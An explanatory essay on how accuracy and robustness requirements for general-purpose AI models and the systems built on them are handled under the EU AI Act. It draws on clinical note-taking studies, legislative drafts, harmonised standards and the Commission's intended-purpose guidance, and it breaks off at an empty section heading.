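# Setting accuracy and robustness requirements for general-purpose AI models whose uses are not known in advance

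## Why accuracy and robustness depend on the use

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. For example, a single large language model behind a chatbot can summarise a meeting, translate a letter, write software or answer a question about tax. Its developer releases it before anyone knows all the ways people will use it. Regulators and buyers still want to know whether the model is accurate enough (it does its task well) and robust enough (it keeps doing so when conditions change), but they cannot judge either without specifying what the model is for.

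Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI in roughly the way older EU laws regulate machinery and medical devices.

### The model, the system and the parties behind them

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is a finished product or service that people can use. According to *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and often found the boundary ambiguous. For neural networks, they propose a working definition in which the model is the trained parameters plus the architecture that connects them, and the system is the model plus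 everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. By that definition, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT, which ran on it in early 2023, was a system.

The distinction matters for accuracy because the parts added around a model change the results. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had language models write clinical notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations, and varied the instructions and the workflow around the model. A version that added a step to break each transcript into separate facts before writing the note produced 25 major hallucinations (invented content that could change a patient's diagnosis or care), compared with 4 in an earlier version without that step. An error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and inputs, and may change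 if any of them changes.

A finished product involves three parties. The model provider develops the general-purpose model and places it on the market. The product maker builds an AI system on someone else's model. The Act calls this party a "downstream provider", a term that *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines broadly enough to include a firm that builds on its own model. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital or a bank.

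In an experiment reported in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it video from camera glasses worn by pharmacists so that it could record which medicines a patient takes. Google is the model provider, the research team did the work of a product maker, and a hospital that adopted the tool would be the deployer. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and this is one of its many uses.

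### Two meanings of accuracy

In statistics and machine learning, accuracy is the number of correct outputs divided by the total number of outputs. It is easy to calculate but can be badly misleading. James Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* gives the example of a cancer that 1% of people have. Test A always answers "no cancer". Test B flags everyone who has the cancer, along with 2% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the cancer, so test A makes 100 errors, an error rate of 1%. Test B makes 198 errors (2% of the 9,900 healthy people), a rate of 1.98%. Test A is more accurate by this measure, but it is useless because it misses all 100 cancers, which test B finds.

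*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the real example of a skin cancer app advertised as having "99.8% accuracy". It notes that melanoma is so rare that a program which never reported it could score about as well across the whole population.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) raised this objection to the draft AI Act in early 2022, and the European Commission has since taken it up. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write the technical standards that will support the Act. It defines accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" that its makers designed it for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one of several possible measures. Accuracy has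 this wider meaning from here on.

*Article 15* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but sets no number. Providers must declare the level and the measure in the instructions for use. High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as certain systems in education, law enforcement or medical devices. *Recital 74*, also published by the Commission, adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that defines "appropriate". They expect the coming standards to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices about acceptable error to providers, and ultimately to the authorities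 that enforce the law.

There is still some time to make those choices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The first date was originally August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus for AI, postponed it (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*).

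If we apply the legal definition of accuracy (the capability to do the task that a system is designed for), a general-purpose model has no accuracy, because it is designed for no particular task. It has only scores on the tests that people have run, and each score measures performance on that test's task. The structure of the Act fits this reading. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the ultimate use. The duty to reach an appropriate accuracy is among the rules for systems, so a model provider can meet its own duties under the Act without anyone having decided how accurate the model must be.

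### Robustness has three blanks to fill

Robustness is how far performance holds when inputs or conditions change. This definition is widely accepted but too vague to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that an existing European document on neural networks describes robustness as keeping up the level of performance under any circumstances. No system meets that description if it is read literally. The paper also considers the usual intuition, that small changes to the input should cause only small changes in the output, and finds that it does not specify which changes and which output are meant, or how small the changes should be.

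A testable robustness claim must specify what should stay stable, under which changes, and how much loss is acceptable (the tolerance). Tamponi and colleagues call the first two "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and argue that the tolerance depends on where the system operates and should be tighter where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. They build on the philosophical work of Freiesleben and Grote, who treat robustness as a relation that also includes the domain in which the claim holds.

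The medication experiment shows how much the blanks matter. Menz and colleagues tested their tool on 100 video recordings of simulated interviews, then tested it again using only the sound from the same recordings.

| What the tool had to record | Correct with video | Correct with sound only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength and form of the medicine | 362 of 372 (97%) | 105 of 372 (28%) |
| Name of the medicine | 363 of 372 (98%) | 297 of 372 (80%) |
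| Dosing directions | 369 of 372 (99%) | 339 of 372 (91%) |
| Reason for taking it | 368 of 372 (99%) | 368 of 372 (99%) |
| All data points, including patient details and notes | 2,114 of 2,160 (98%) | 1,750 of 2,160 (81%) |

Whether this tool is robust to losing the picture depends on what information is needed. It is completely robust for the reason a patient takes a medicine, but not at all for the strength of the tablet, presumably because people seldom read the label aloud. For dosing directions, robustness depends on the tolerance, since a drop of eight percentage points passes if the limit is ten but fails if it is five.

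The answer also changes with the kind of error. Missing entries went from 10 to 358 without the picture, while false entries went only from 36 to 52, a difference that could be chance. Someone who needs a complete list would call the tool fragile, and someone who worries only about false entries might call it fairly robust. (The team had tuned its instructions on video, so some tuning for sound would probably narrow the gap.)

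The relevant changes also differ between uses. Tamponi and colleagues note that a self-driving car needs protection against adversarial attacks (inputs that someone has manipulated to cause a mistake), whereas an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not.

### The same 1% in two uses

Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of the summaries it writes. An office uses it to draft internal notes of meetings. Most readers were at the meeting, so a mistake usually leads only to a correction or a confused email. A clinic then uses the same model to summarise the drug doses in patients' records. The error rate is still 1%, but a mistake can now lead to a patient receiving the wrong dose. The office can reasonably accept the model as it is. The clinic probably can't, unless somebody checks each dose against the record, in which case it is relying on the checker.

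Real figures from medicine are close to the invented one. Asgari and colleagues, who work at Tortus AI, a company that sells note-writing tools, had doctors check 12,999 sentences from all 18 versions of their set-up. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of them, or 1.47%. But 84 of the 191 were major, which is about one for every five or six of the 450 notes the sentences came from. Menz and colleagues' tool was right 98% of the time with video, and its errors included recording a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg and a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. The 2026 review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes another trial, in which 5.3% of 356 AI-drafted notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

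A clinic can't decide whether to use such a tool from these numbers alone. The acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of an error, who is likely to catch it, and what the tool replaces. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes written by people also contain at least one error and four omissions on average.

Even within one use, some kinds of error are more serious than others. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial note-writing products, and four doctors rated the severity of each error. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. The doctors rated 5.3% of omissions as very relevant or worse, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. A product that halved its omissions and doubled its hallucinations would make far fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them would be serious.

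There is little reason to expect the model's error rate to stay at 1% when the model moves from the office to the clinic, so the invented example is optimistic in assuming it. Even among Draper and colleagues' short consultations, all in primary care, the typical number of errors per summary ranged from zero for a headache to five for a rash. Whatever limit the clinic sets, a model's good record on meeting notes is weak evidence that it will report drug doses accurately.

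Holding every general-purpose model to the standard of its most demanding use would keep models out of many uses where their errors do little harm, and nobody knows in advance what the most demanding use will be. More fundamentally, uses cannot simply be ranked from lenient to strict. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should reject anything doubtful, even if it loses some harmless videos. The shoplifting system may be set to flag anything doubtful, even if it raises some false alarms. Each use tolerates the kind of error that the other must avoid, so no single setting is the strict one for both.

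### Where a requirement can attach

A regulator or developer can attach a requirement to four things. The broadest is the model itself, which must then meet a minimum, or model floor, whatever people use it for. The second is the declared purpose, which is the use a provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The declared purpose also has legal effects of its own. The third is a tier of uses whose errors do comparable harm. Every use in the tier faces the same error limit, which is the highest acceptable rate of a defined error. The fourth is a single tested use, where the system must pass a test based only on that use's tasks, inputs, users and errors.

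A model floor, the minimum standard for the model itself, covers uses that nobody foresaw, but it can include little that is specific to any of them. Testing one use gives much better evidence, but only about that use. In practice, most requirements will need both. The sections below follow the steps of setting a requirement: deciding who must meet it, writing down the purpose, sorting uses by harm, choosing measures and sample sizes, setting the model floor, specifying robustness, testing each use, and giving the evidence to the product makers who depend on it.

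## Deciding who must meet the requirement

A minimum standard for a model binds the model's provider, while a standard for a particular use binds whoever builds the system for that use. The choice between them therefore determines who has to do the testing, pay for it and answer for failures. Between 2022 and 2024, European lawmakers drafted three answers to the question of who must comply. They dropped two of them, but another regulator could easily propose either one again.

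### Three answers in three drafts

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI. The member states' governments added some in their common position, which the Council of the EU announced on 6 December in a press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). Article 4b of the Council's text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), required general-purpose AI systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems or as components" of them to "comply with the requirements established in Title III, Chapter 2", which included accuracy and robustness. Although the article refers to "systems", the rules also covered a pre-trained model on its own, open-source or not, even if the customer meant to train it further.

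The duty would have started only once the Commission had adopted implementing acts, detailed rules that it makes under a law with the member states' approval. The Commission would have had up to 18 months to write these acts, which would "specify and adapt" the high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected to this postponement, arguing that lawmakers should not leave so central a question to the EU's administration. The objection had merit, since the Council had decided who must meet the requirement before its content was settled.

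Article 4b itself had another problem. The high-risk requirements depend on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose system has no single one. The Council proposed that "intended purpose" should mean "possible use" as a high-risk system, but the same draft defined performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Together, the two provisions would apparently have required a provider to show that its model could do every high-risk job somebody might give it, from screening job applicants to prioritising emergency calls. No provider can list all those jobs, and some of them need opposite settings, like the filter for children's videos and the shoplifting detector. The implementing acts might have narrowed the duty to something workable, but it was largely unclear from the draft how they would do so.

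Under Article 4c, a provider escaped the duty if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The provider of a popular chatbot would find it hard to deny having such reasons. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, predicted that broad rules would cut Europe off from general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. Employers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Article 4c makes it plausible, because forbidding high-risk uses would have been much cheaper for providers than testing for them.

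The European Parliament adopted its own amendments on 14 June 2023, and these covered the model itself, before anyone builds it into a system. They called it a foundation model, which Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* defines as a model trained "on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Under Article 28b, as CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) summarises it, a provider would have had to design the model for "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability" and several other qualities throughout its lifecycle. The amendments put this duty in the law itself instead of leaving it to implementing acts.

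The word "appropriate" was the problem in Article 28b, because a level of performance has to be appropriate *to* some use, and the article did not name one. One provider could have pointed to its results on school exams and another to its results on computer code, and an authority would have had no obvious ground for rejecting either. Parliament foresaw part of this problem. In its official text on EUR-Lex, an amended Article 41 would have let the Commission write common specifications (technical rules that stand in for missing standards) for Article 28b as well as for high-risk systems. But the people writing them would still have had to decide what the level of performance should be appropriate to.

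The two institutions then tried to merge their drafts. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains a compromise dated 28 November 2023, eight days before the last round of negotiations. It would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". A general-purpose *system* that people could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose would have had to meet adapted high-risk requirements, and its provider would have had to name the high-risk uses in the instructions. A provider that wanted to exclude such uses would have needed technical means to prevent them, such as blocking certain requests, and not just a sentence in the terms of use.

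The final Act kept neither duty in that form. Article 15, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only high-risk systems. Paragraph 1 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's levels and measures. The provider of the *system* is responsible for meeting Article 15, whether it is a firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model or a model developer that sells such a tool itself.

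### What each party knows and controls

There are good reasons to make the model provider responsible for meeting the requirement, starting with its control over training. If a model tends to confuse milligrams with micrograms, a product maker can add a warning to the instructions or a check on the output, but often it can't retrain the model. The provider also knows more about the model's weaknesses, because it has its own test results and hears complaints from many customers. And one repair by the provider can fix the same fault in many products. The article *A law for foundation models*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes these models as the building block for "thousands of downstream single-purpose AI systems". If five hundred products share a fault that the provider doesn't have to fix, five hundred firms must each find it, and some will be too small to do so.

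These are strong arguments for making providers disclose and repair faults, but weaker ones for making them reach a given level of accuracy, because providers don't know what that level should be.

The product maker knows, or can find out, the task, the kind of records that go in, who will read the output and whether anyone will check it. It also makes choices that change the error rate, such as adding the workflow step that multiplied the major hallucinations in the notes from Asgari and colleagues' study. BusinessEurope made the legal version of this argument, saying that the Act regulates according to risk and that risk comes from the use.

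An invented example shows how far the product maker's choices can matter. Suppose that a regulator accepts a wrong dose in at most 0.2% of summaries:

- Product A uses a model that gets 2% of doses wrong, but it compares each dose with the prescription record and catches nine errors in ten. Only 0.2% of its summaries reach a doctor with a wrong dose, so it passes.
- Product B uses a better model, with 0.5% wrong, and a weaker check that catches half of the errors. Its final rate is 0.25%, so it fails.

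The model in the safer product would have failed any limit between 0.5% and 2% set on the model alone, while the model in the other product would have passed.

Who must meet the requirement also depends on how the provider releases the model. Some models are available only through an interface, where the product maker sends requests to the provider's computers and gets answers back. Others have downloadable weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy.

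| Question | Model behind an interface | Model with downloadable weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can repair the model after release? | The provider, for all customers at once | Anyone with the skill, but only in their own copy |
| Who can see how people use it? | The product maker, and the provider to some extent | The product maker, but usually not the provider |
| Can the model change after the product maker has tested it? | Yes, unless the provider keeps the old version available | Only if the product maker changes it |
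| What can the product maker examine? | Mostly the outputs | The outputs and the model's internal workings |

The case for making the model provider meet the requirement is strongest when the model is offered through an interface, because the provider can still repair the model and may notice when something goes wrong. But an update that improves the average answer may make a particular product worse, and it leaves the product maker with test results for a model its customers no longer use. A provider that keeps control of the model should at least announce changes and keep old versions running long enough for product makers to test the new one.

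A provider that releases downloadable weights loses most of its control over the model on the day of release. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so duties on the provider have to apply before release. The case for placing the requirement on the product maker gets stronger, because the product maker can freeze its copy, inspect it and train it further. Further training can also invalidate the original provider's measurements. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) accordingly treats "fine-tuners", who retrain an existing model, as separate from both the original providers and the firms that integrate a model into a product. A firm that retrains a model and then builds a product on it is best placed to test the result.

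EU lawmakers have since made a similar distinction in rules on intimate images, but nothing comparable exists for accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Its recitals call for more follow-up from providers that keep "effective control", for example through a web interface, and make allowance for open-source releases when judging which corrections are reasonable.

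On balance, the final Act was right to place the accuracy duty on the maker of the finished system. Only the finished system has a purpose against which accuracy can be judged, however the provider releases the model. But a small product maker is then responsible for a component it may be unable to inspect or change, so it depends on what the model provider is required to tell it.

### What model providers do owe

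Article 53 applies to nearly all general-purpose models. The provider must document the model, including how it trained and tested it and the results of its evaluations, and give the documents to the authorities on request. It must give product makers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. A provider can meet these requirements with a mediocre model, because it has to record its evaluation results but not reach any particular score.

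Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. This exemption complicates accuracy requirements because product makers that download these models may get the least information about how the developer trained them, despite having the most freedom to test them.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk and keeps the evaluation duty from the November 2023 compromise. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Like an accuracy test, the evaluation involves running a model on a set of tasks and recording the results, but here accuracy can count against a model. The compromise text described systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact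 capabilities" of models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. If an evaluator tests whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, for example, accurate answers are more worrying than wrong ones.

The duty also applies to different models than an accuracy requirement would. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The compromise had proposed 10<sup>26</sup>, with a separate test of 10,000 business users in the EU. A small, cheap model that makes many mistakes is well below this threshold, so Article 55 does not apply to it. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI*, found it difficult even to align systemic risk with high capability, and called for more clarity about benchmarks.

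Testing for systemic risk overlaps somewhat with testing for ordinary accuracy. If thousands of products rely on one model, a single error in it could do enough harm to count as systemic, so a provider that took this risk seriously would also test for some ordinary mistakes. But it would be looking for faults that could spread widely, and passing these tests would not show that the model is accurate enough for any particular product.

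### When the duty starts

The EU's amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 15, 53 and 55, but it moved the start of Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety laws. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Secondary sources disagree about when the regulation was adopted; the Official Journal gives its date as 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

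The Act's duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, so providers must now document their models. The Act doesn't yet require product makers to make accurate products, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, may.

Some products will be exempt from Article 15 for longer, and others will meet it in another form. A system already on the market when the duty starts has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The same rule applies to further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exception could be large for products built on general-purpose models. A firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without ever meeting Article 15, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying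 model counts as a significant change. It probably should, because errors can differ so much between models, but a firm would have a reason to argue otherwise.

For machinery, the requirements will come through the EU's machinery law instead of directly from the AI Act. For certain other products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act where existing safety law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to say where. A product maker in one of these sectors can't yet be sure which legal text will contain its accuracy requirement.

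Who enforces the requirement also depends on who developed the system and the model. National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, supervises a system if the same company or group developed both it and the model. Exceptions include products under EU safety law and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or banks themselves provide.

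### The missing standards

The European Union justified the delay largely by the lateness of the harmonised standards, which are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into specifications a firm can follow. Under the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets Articles 9 to 15 if it follows the relevant standards, as far as those standards cover the requirements. The presumption begins only when the Official Journal cites the standard. Without a cited standard, a product maker has to defend its own view of what level of accuracy and robustness is appropriate.

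In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target. The standard on accuracy will almost certainly miss that target, and it is hard to find because its number has changed more than once.

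The standard belongs to a series called EN 18229. In May 2025, the catalogue of the German standards body listed Part 2 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* as "Accuracy and robustness", and papers as late as April 2026 cite the draft, prEN 18229-2, for both subjects. That numbering was out of date by July 2026. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. Accuracy is now Part 4, a project that DIN records as starting on 4 August 2026. Another DIN entry still gives the 2026 draft of Part 2 its old title, although the summary below it describes transparency.

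Part 4 must go through drafting, public comment, a vote and citation in the Official Journal in the roughly sixteen months between its start and the first application date. Even if it is finished on time, it may not contain the error limit that a product maker wants. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as requirements and guidance for the accuracy of AI systems that are "not specific to any particular sector". Such a document can explain how to choose and justify an error limit, but it can hardly set one for a specific use such as drug dosing.

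Article 15 requires robustness, but there is not yet an identifiable European standard for it. Robustness is missing from the title and published scope of Part 4, and no European standard on the Luxembourg list has the word in its title. The drafters may still cover it in Part 4 or in a later document. They could also cover some of it in the separate cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, but that would suit deliberate attacks better than ordinary changes such as a noisy recording or an unfamiliar form.

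None of this work is for models on their own. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* is a guide for providers of high-risk systems, and by October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models. Model providers can instead use a code of practice to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55, if the Commission has judged the code adequate. The compromise of November 2023 would have given an approved code the same presumption of conformity as a standard, but the 2026 regulation states that codes do not have that effect.

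A product maker that needs to show robustness before then can use the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, which the Luxembourg list includes among published standards. Following the series does not give the maker the Act's presumption of conformity, and the maker still has to decide which changes matter for its use.

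## Writing down the intended purpose

The accuracy a system needs depends on its use, so somebody has to write that use down. Product law requires the provider to do this and holds the product to the provider's statement. A company that sells a kitchen scale has to make it accurate enough for flour, but if it advertises the same scale to pharmacists, it has to make it accurate enough for medicines.

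The AI Act applies this idea to software that can do a very wide range of jobs. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence of that intention is what the provider says in its instructions, promotional and sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Advertisements therefore count as well as the manual, which matters when different departments write them.

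In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk and is then the basis for judging whether it meets the high-risk requirements, including accuracy. Suppose a provider writes that its tool "ranks applicants for warehouse jobs from their application forms". This purpose makes the tool high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list. A tester can also tell from it which forms to collect and which outputs to check.

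However, Article 15 does not apply if the intended purpose includes no high-risk use. The provider's statement of purpose can therefore determine whether the Act requires a particular level of accuracy, and what that level is. This gives providers good reason to write the statement carefully, but it may also lead them to be evasive.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines a second category, reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is a use outside the intended purpose that the provider could still expect, given how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems. For example, the provider of an assistant sold for summarising meetings could easily predict that a personnel manager might paste in forty CVs and ask for the best five.

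Intended use and foreseeable misuse have different legal effects. The provider of a high-risk system must consider foreseeable misuse when assessing the system's risks, but misuse does not turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, also reads the Commission's draft to mean that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. If ranking CVs counts as an intended use of the meeting assistant, its maker has to show that the rankings are accurate enough, but Article 15 does not require any particular accuracy if the ranking counts as misuse.

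The provider can't wait to see how customers use a system before deciding whether it is high-risk. In the part of the draft on listed uses, the European Commission explains that the provider must assess the intended use before putting the system on the market, and that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

### What the Commission's draft adds

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July. They will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (September 2026), the European Partnership for Democracy expected the final version by the end of the year. The rest of this section describes the May draft, so providers should check the adopted wording before relying on it.

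Paragraph 11 requires little more than clarity. Providers should describe what the system does and its intended use, "leaving no ambiguity". If they intend it for several contexts, they should describe each one.

Paragraph 12 matters most for general-purpose products. It covers any system that a provider's materials describe as suitable for "a generality of contexts and functions", unless the same materials consistently restrict it or rule out high-risk uses. Authorities would treat such a system as intended for high-risk uses too, and therefore as high-risk, "in particular" where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

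Under the same paragraph, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. Any limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment itself, and the national market surveillance authorities supervise it.

Paragraph 12 is about systems, so the firm that builds an assistant around a model has to write the purpose statement, but a developer that supplies only the model does not.

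In the draft, the European Commission also says that human involvement can't change what a system is for, so a provider can't make a recruitment tool low-risk simply by adding that a person must review each result. Splitting a product into modules doesn't help either, because the Commission treats several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about someone.

There is still a legitimate exemption for minor tasks. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk category, even though its purpose includes a listed use, if the system does one of the following:

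- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that comes later

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, health or reliability.

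The Commission's example of a narrow procedural task could almost serve as a template for a purpose statement. A system for visa files could qualify for the exemption if it converts scanned documents into text, puts them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. It must not rank documents in a way that evaluates them, hide any of them, label them "useful" or "less useful", or suggest what to do next. The description "helps officers process visa applications" could fit the same software, but it would give an authority no reason to grant the exemption.

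The longer description is also easy to test, because someone can count how many documents end up in the wrong folder. But Article 15 doesn't require a system that qualifies for the exemption to file documents accurately, even though an applicant could suffer if an officer never finds the misfiled evidence.

### Whether every general assistant becomes high-risk

Smith (2026) states his reading of paragraph 12 in his title, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though it first argues that users define the purpose of a multi-purpose system because they choose what to do with it. That argument is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. The firm then reads paragraph 12 as in effect presuming that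 broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly excluded them. It adds that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, so excluding such uses in the terms of service may be useless to them.

The software industry mainly objects that the presumption is too broad. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Business Software Alliance (BSA) told the Commission that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category". Paragraph 90 denies the exemption for minor tasks to parts of larger systems that influence decisions about individuals. BSA asked for examples of contracts and documents that limit high-risk uses well enough. It also proposed that a general-purpose system should not be considered high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as not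 specifically designed for high-risk uses.

The request for examples is reasonable, but the proposed rule would exempt nearly every general-purpose product, because almost none are specifically designed for recruitment. A provider could truthfully say this about its product and still recommend it to recruiters in the same document.

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) made a better legal point in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It argued that paragraph 12 makes it difficult to tell an intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, because both involve whether a use is "reasonably foreseeable". The objection is partly right. Under paragraph 12, a foreseeable use counts as intended only if the provider also markets the system broadly and doesn't exclude that use. The manager's request for the best five CVs can therefore still be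 misuse if the provider has properly excluded it, but the same request becomes an intended use if the provider's materials are broad and don't mention it. The words "in particular" also leave open whether an unforeseeable use could count as intended, which it surely shouldn't, because nobody could have tested for it.

DIHK asked for sample wording, positive and negative examples, a self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information a purpose statement needs. The Commission should provide them, because small firms will otherwise pay lawyers for uncertain advice on what to write.

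abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, makes the main defence of paragraph 12 in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. He replies that the industry misrepresents the paragraph, which does not make a system high-risk merely for being capable. He argues that a provider can't sell an assistant for every use and skip the obligations. It can comply for the high-risk parts of its product, treat the whole product as high-risk, or offer a version that actually blocks high-risk uses.

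His reading fits the text better than BSA's. Paragraph 12 would put many current products in the high-risk category, but mostly because of how their providers describe them, and providers can change those descriptions. It is much less clear how effective an exclusion has to be.

### Safeguards as evidence of purpose

The draft's section on elections comes closest to an answer. Systems intended to influence how people vote are on the high-risk list, and any capable chatbot can tell someone which party to choose. EPD reports that the draft excludes from that list general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" against this. Examples are a chatbot that clearly replies that it can't give voting advice and one that gives only neutral facts, such as how to register and where to find the candidates' websites. EPD understands the draft to mean that a chatbot without such a safeguard can count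 as a voter advice tool, which is high-risk.

EPD welcomed this but complained that the rule was "somewhat buried in the drafting". EPD asked the Commission to state when general-purpose chatbots fall within the election category and which safeguards are enough to keep them out.

The election example is useful beyond elections because it treats the product's behaviour as part of the evidence of what the provider intended. It also makes an exclusion testable. A tester can ask the chatbot for voting advice in several hundred different ways and count how often it gives any. A regulator could then limit how often the chatbot may break the exclusion, as it would for wrong drug doses.

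Under American medical-device law, too, intended use depends on more than the provider's written statements. A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this intent from their claims and advertisements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. It can also consider a firm's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that the firm neither labels nor advertises it for. However, if a device is already lawfully on the market, the firm's knowledge that health professionals use it for an unapproved purpose is not enough by itself to show intent.

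Article 3(12) lists mostly documents and statements, whereas the American regulation lets the FDA weigh almost any relevant fact. The American approach makes it harder for a firm to use a disclaimer to avoid regulation, but also harder for an honest firm to know in advance what intended purpose the law will assign to its product. That is a serious drawback for a chatbot that people ask about everything. The Commission's safeguard test seems a sensible compromise, if the Commission can define "sufficient".

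### A purpose statement for an office assistant

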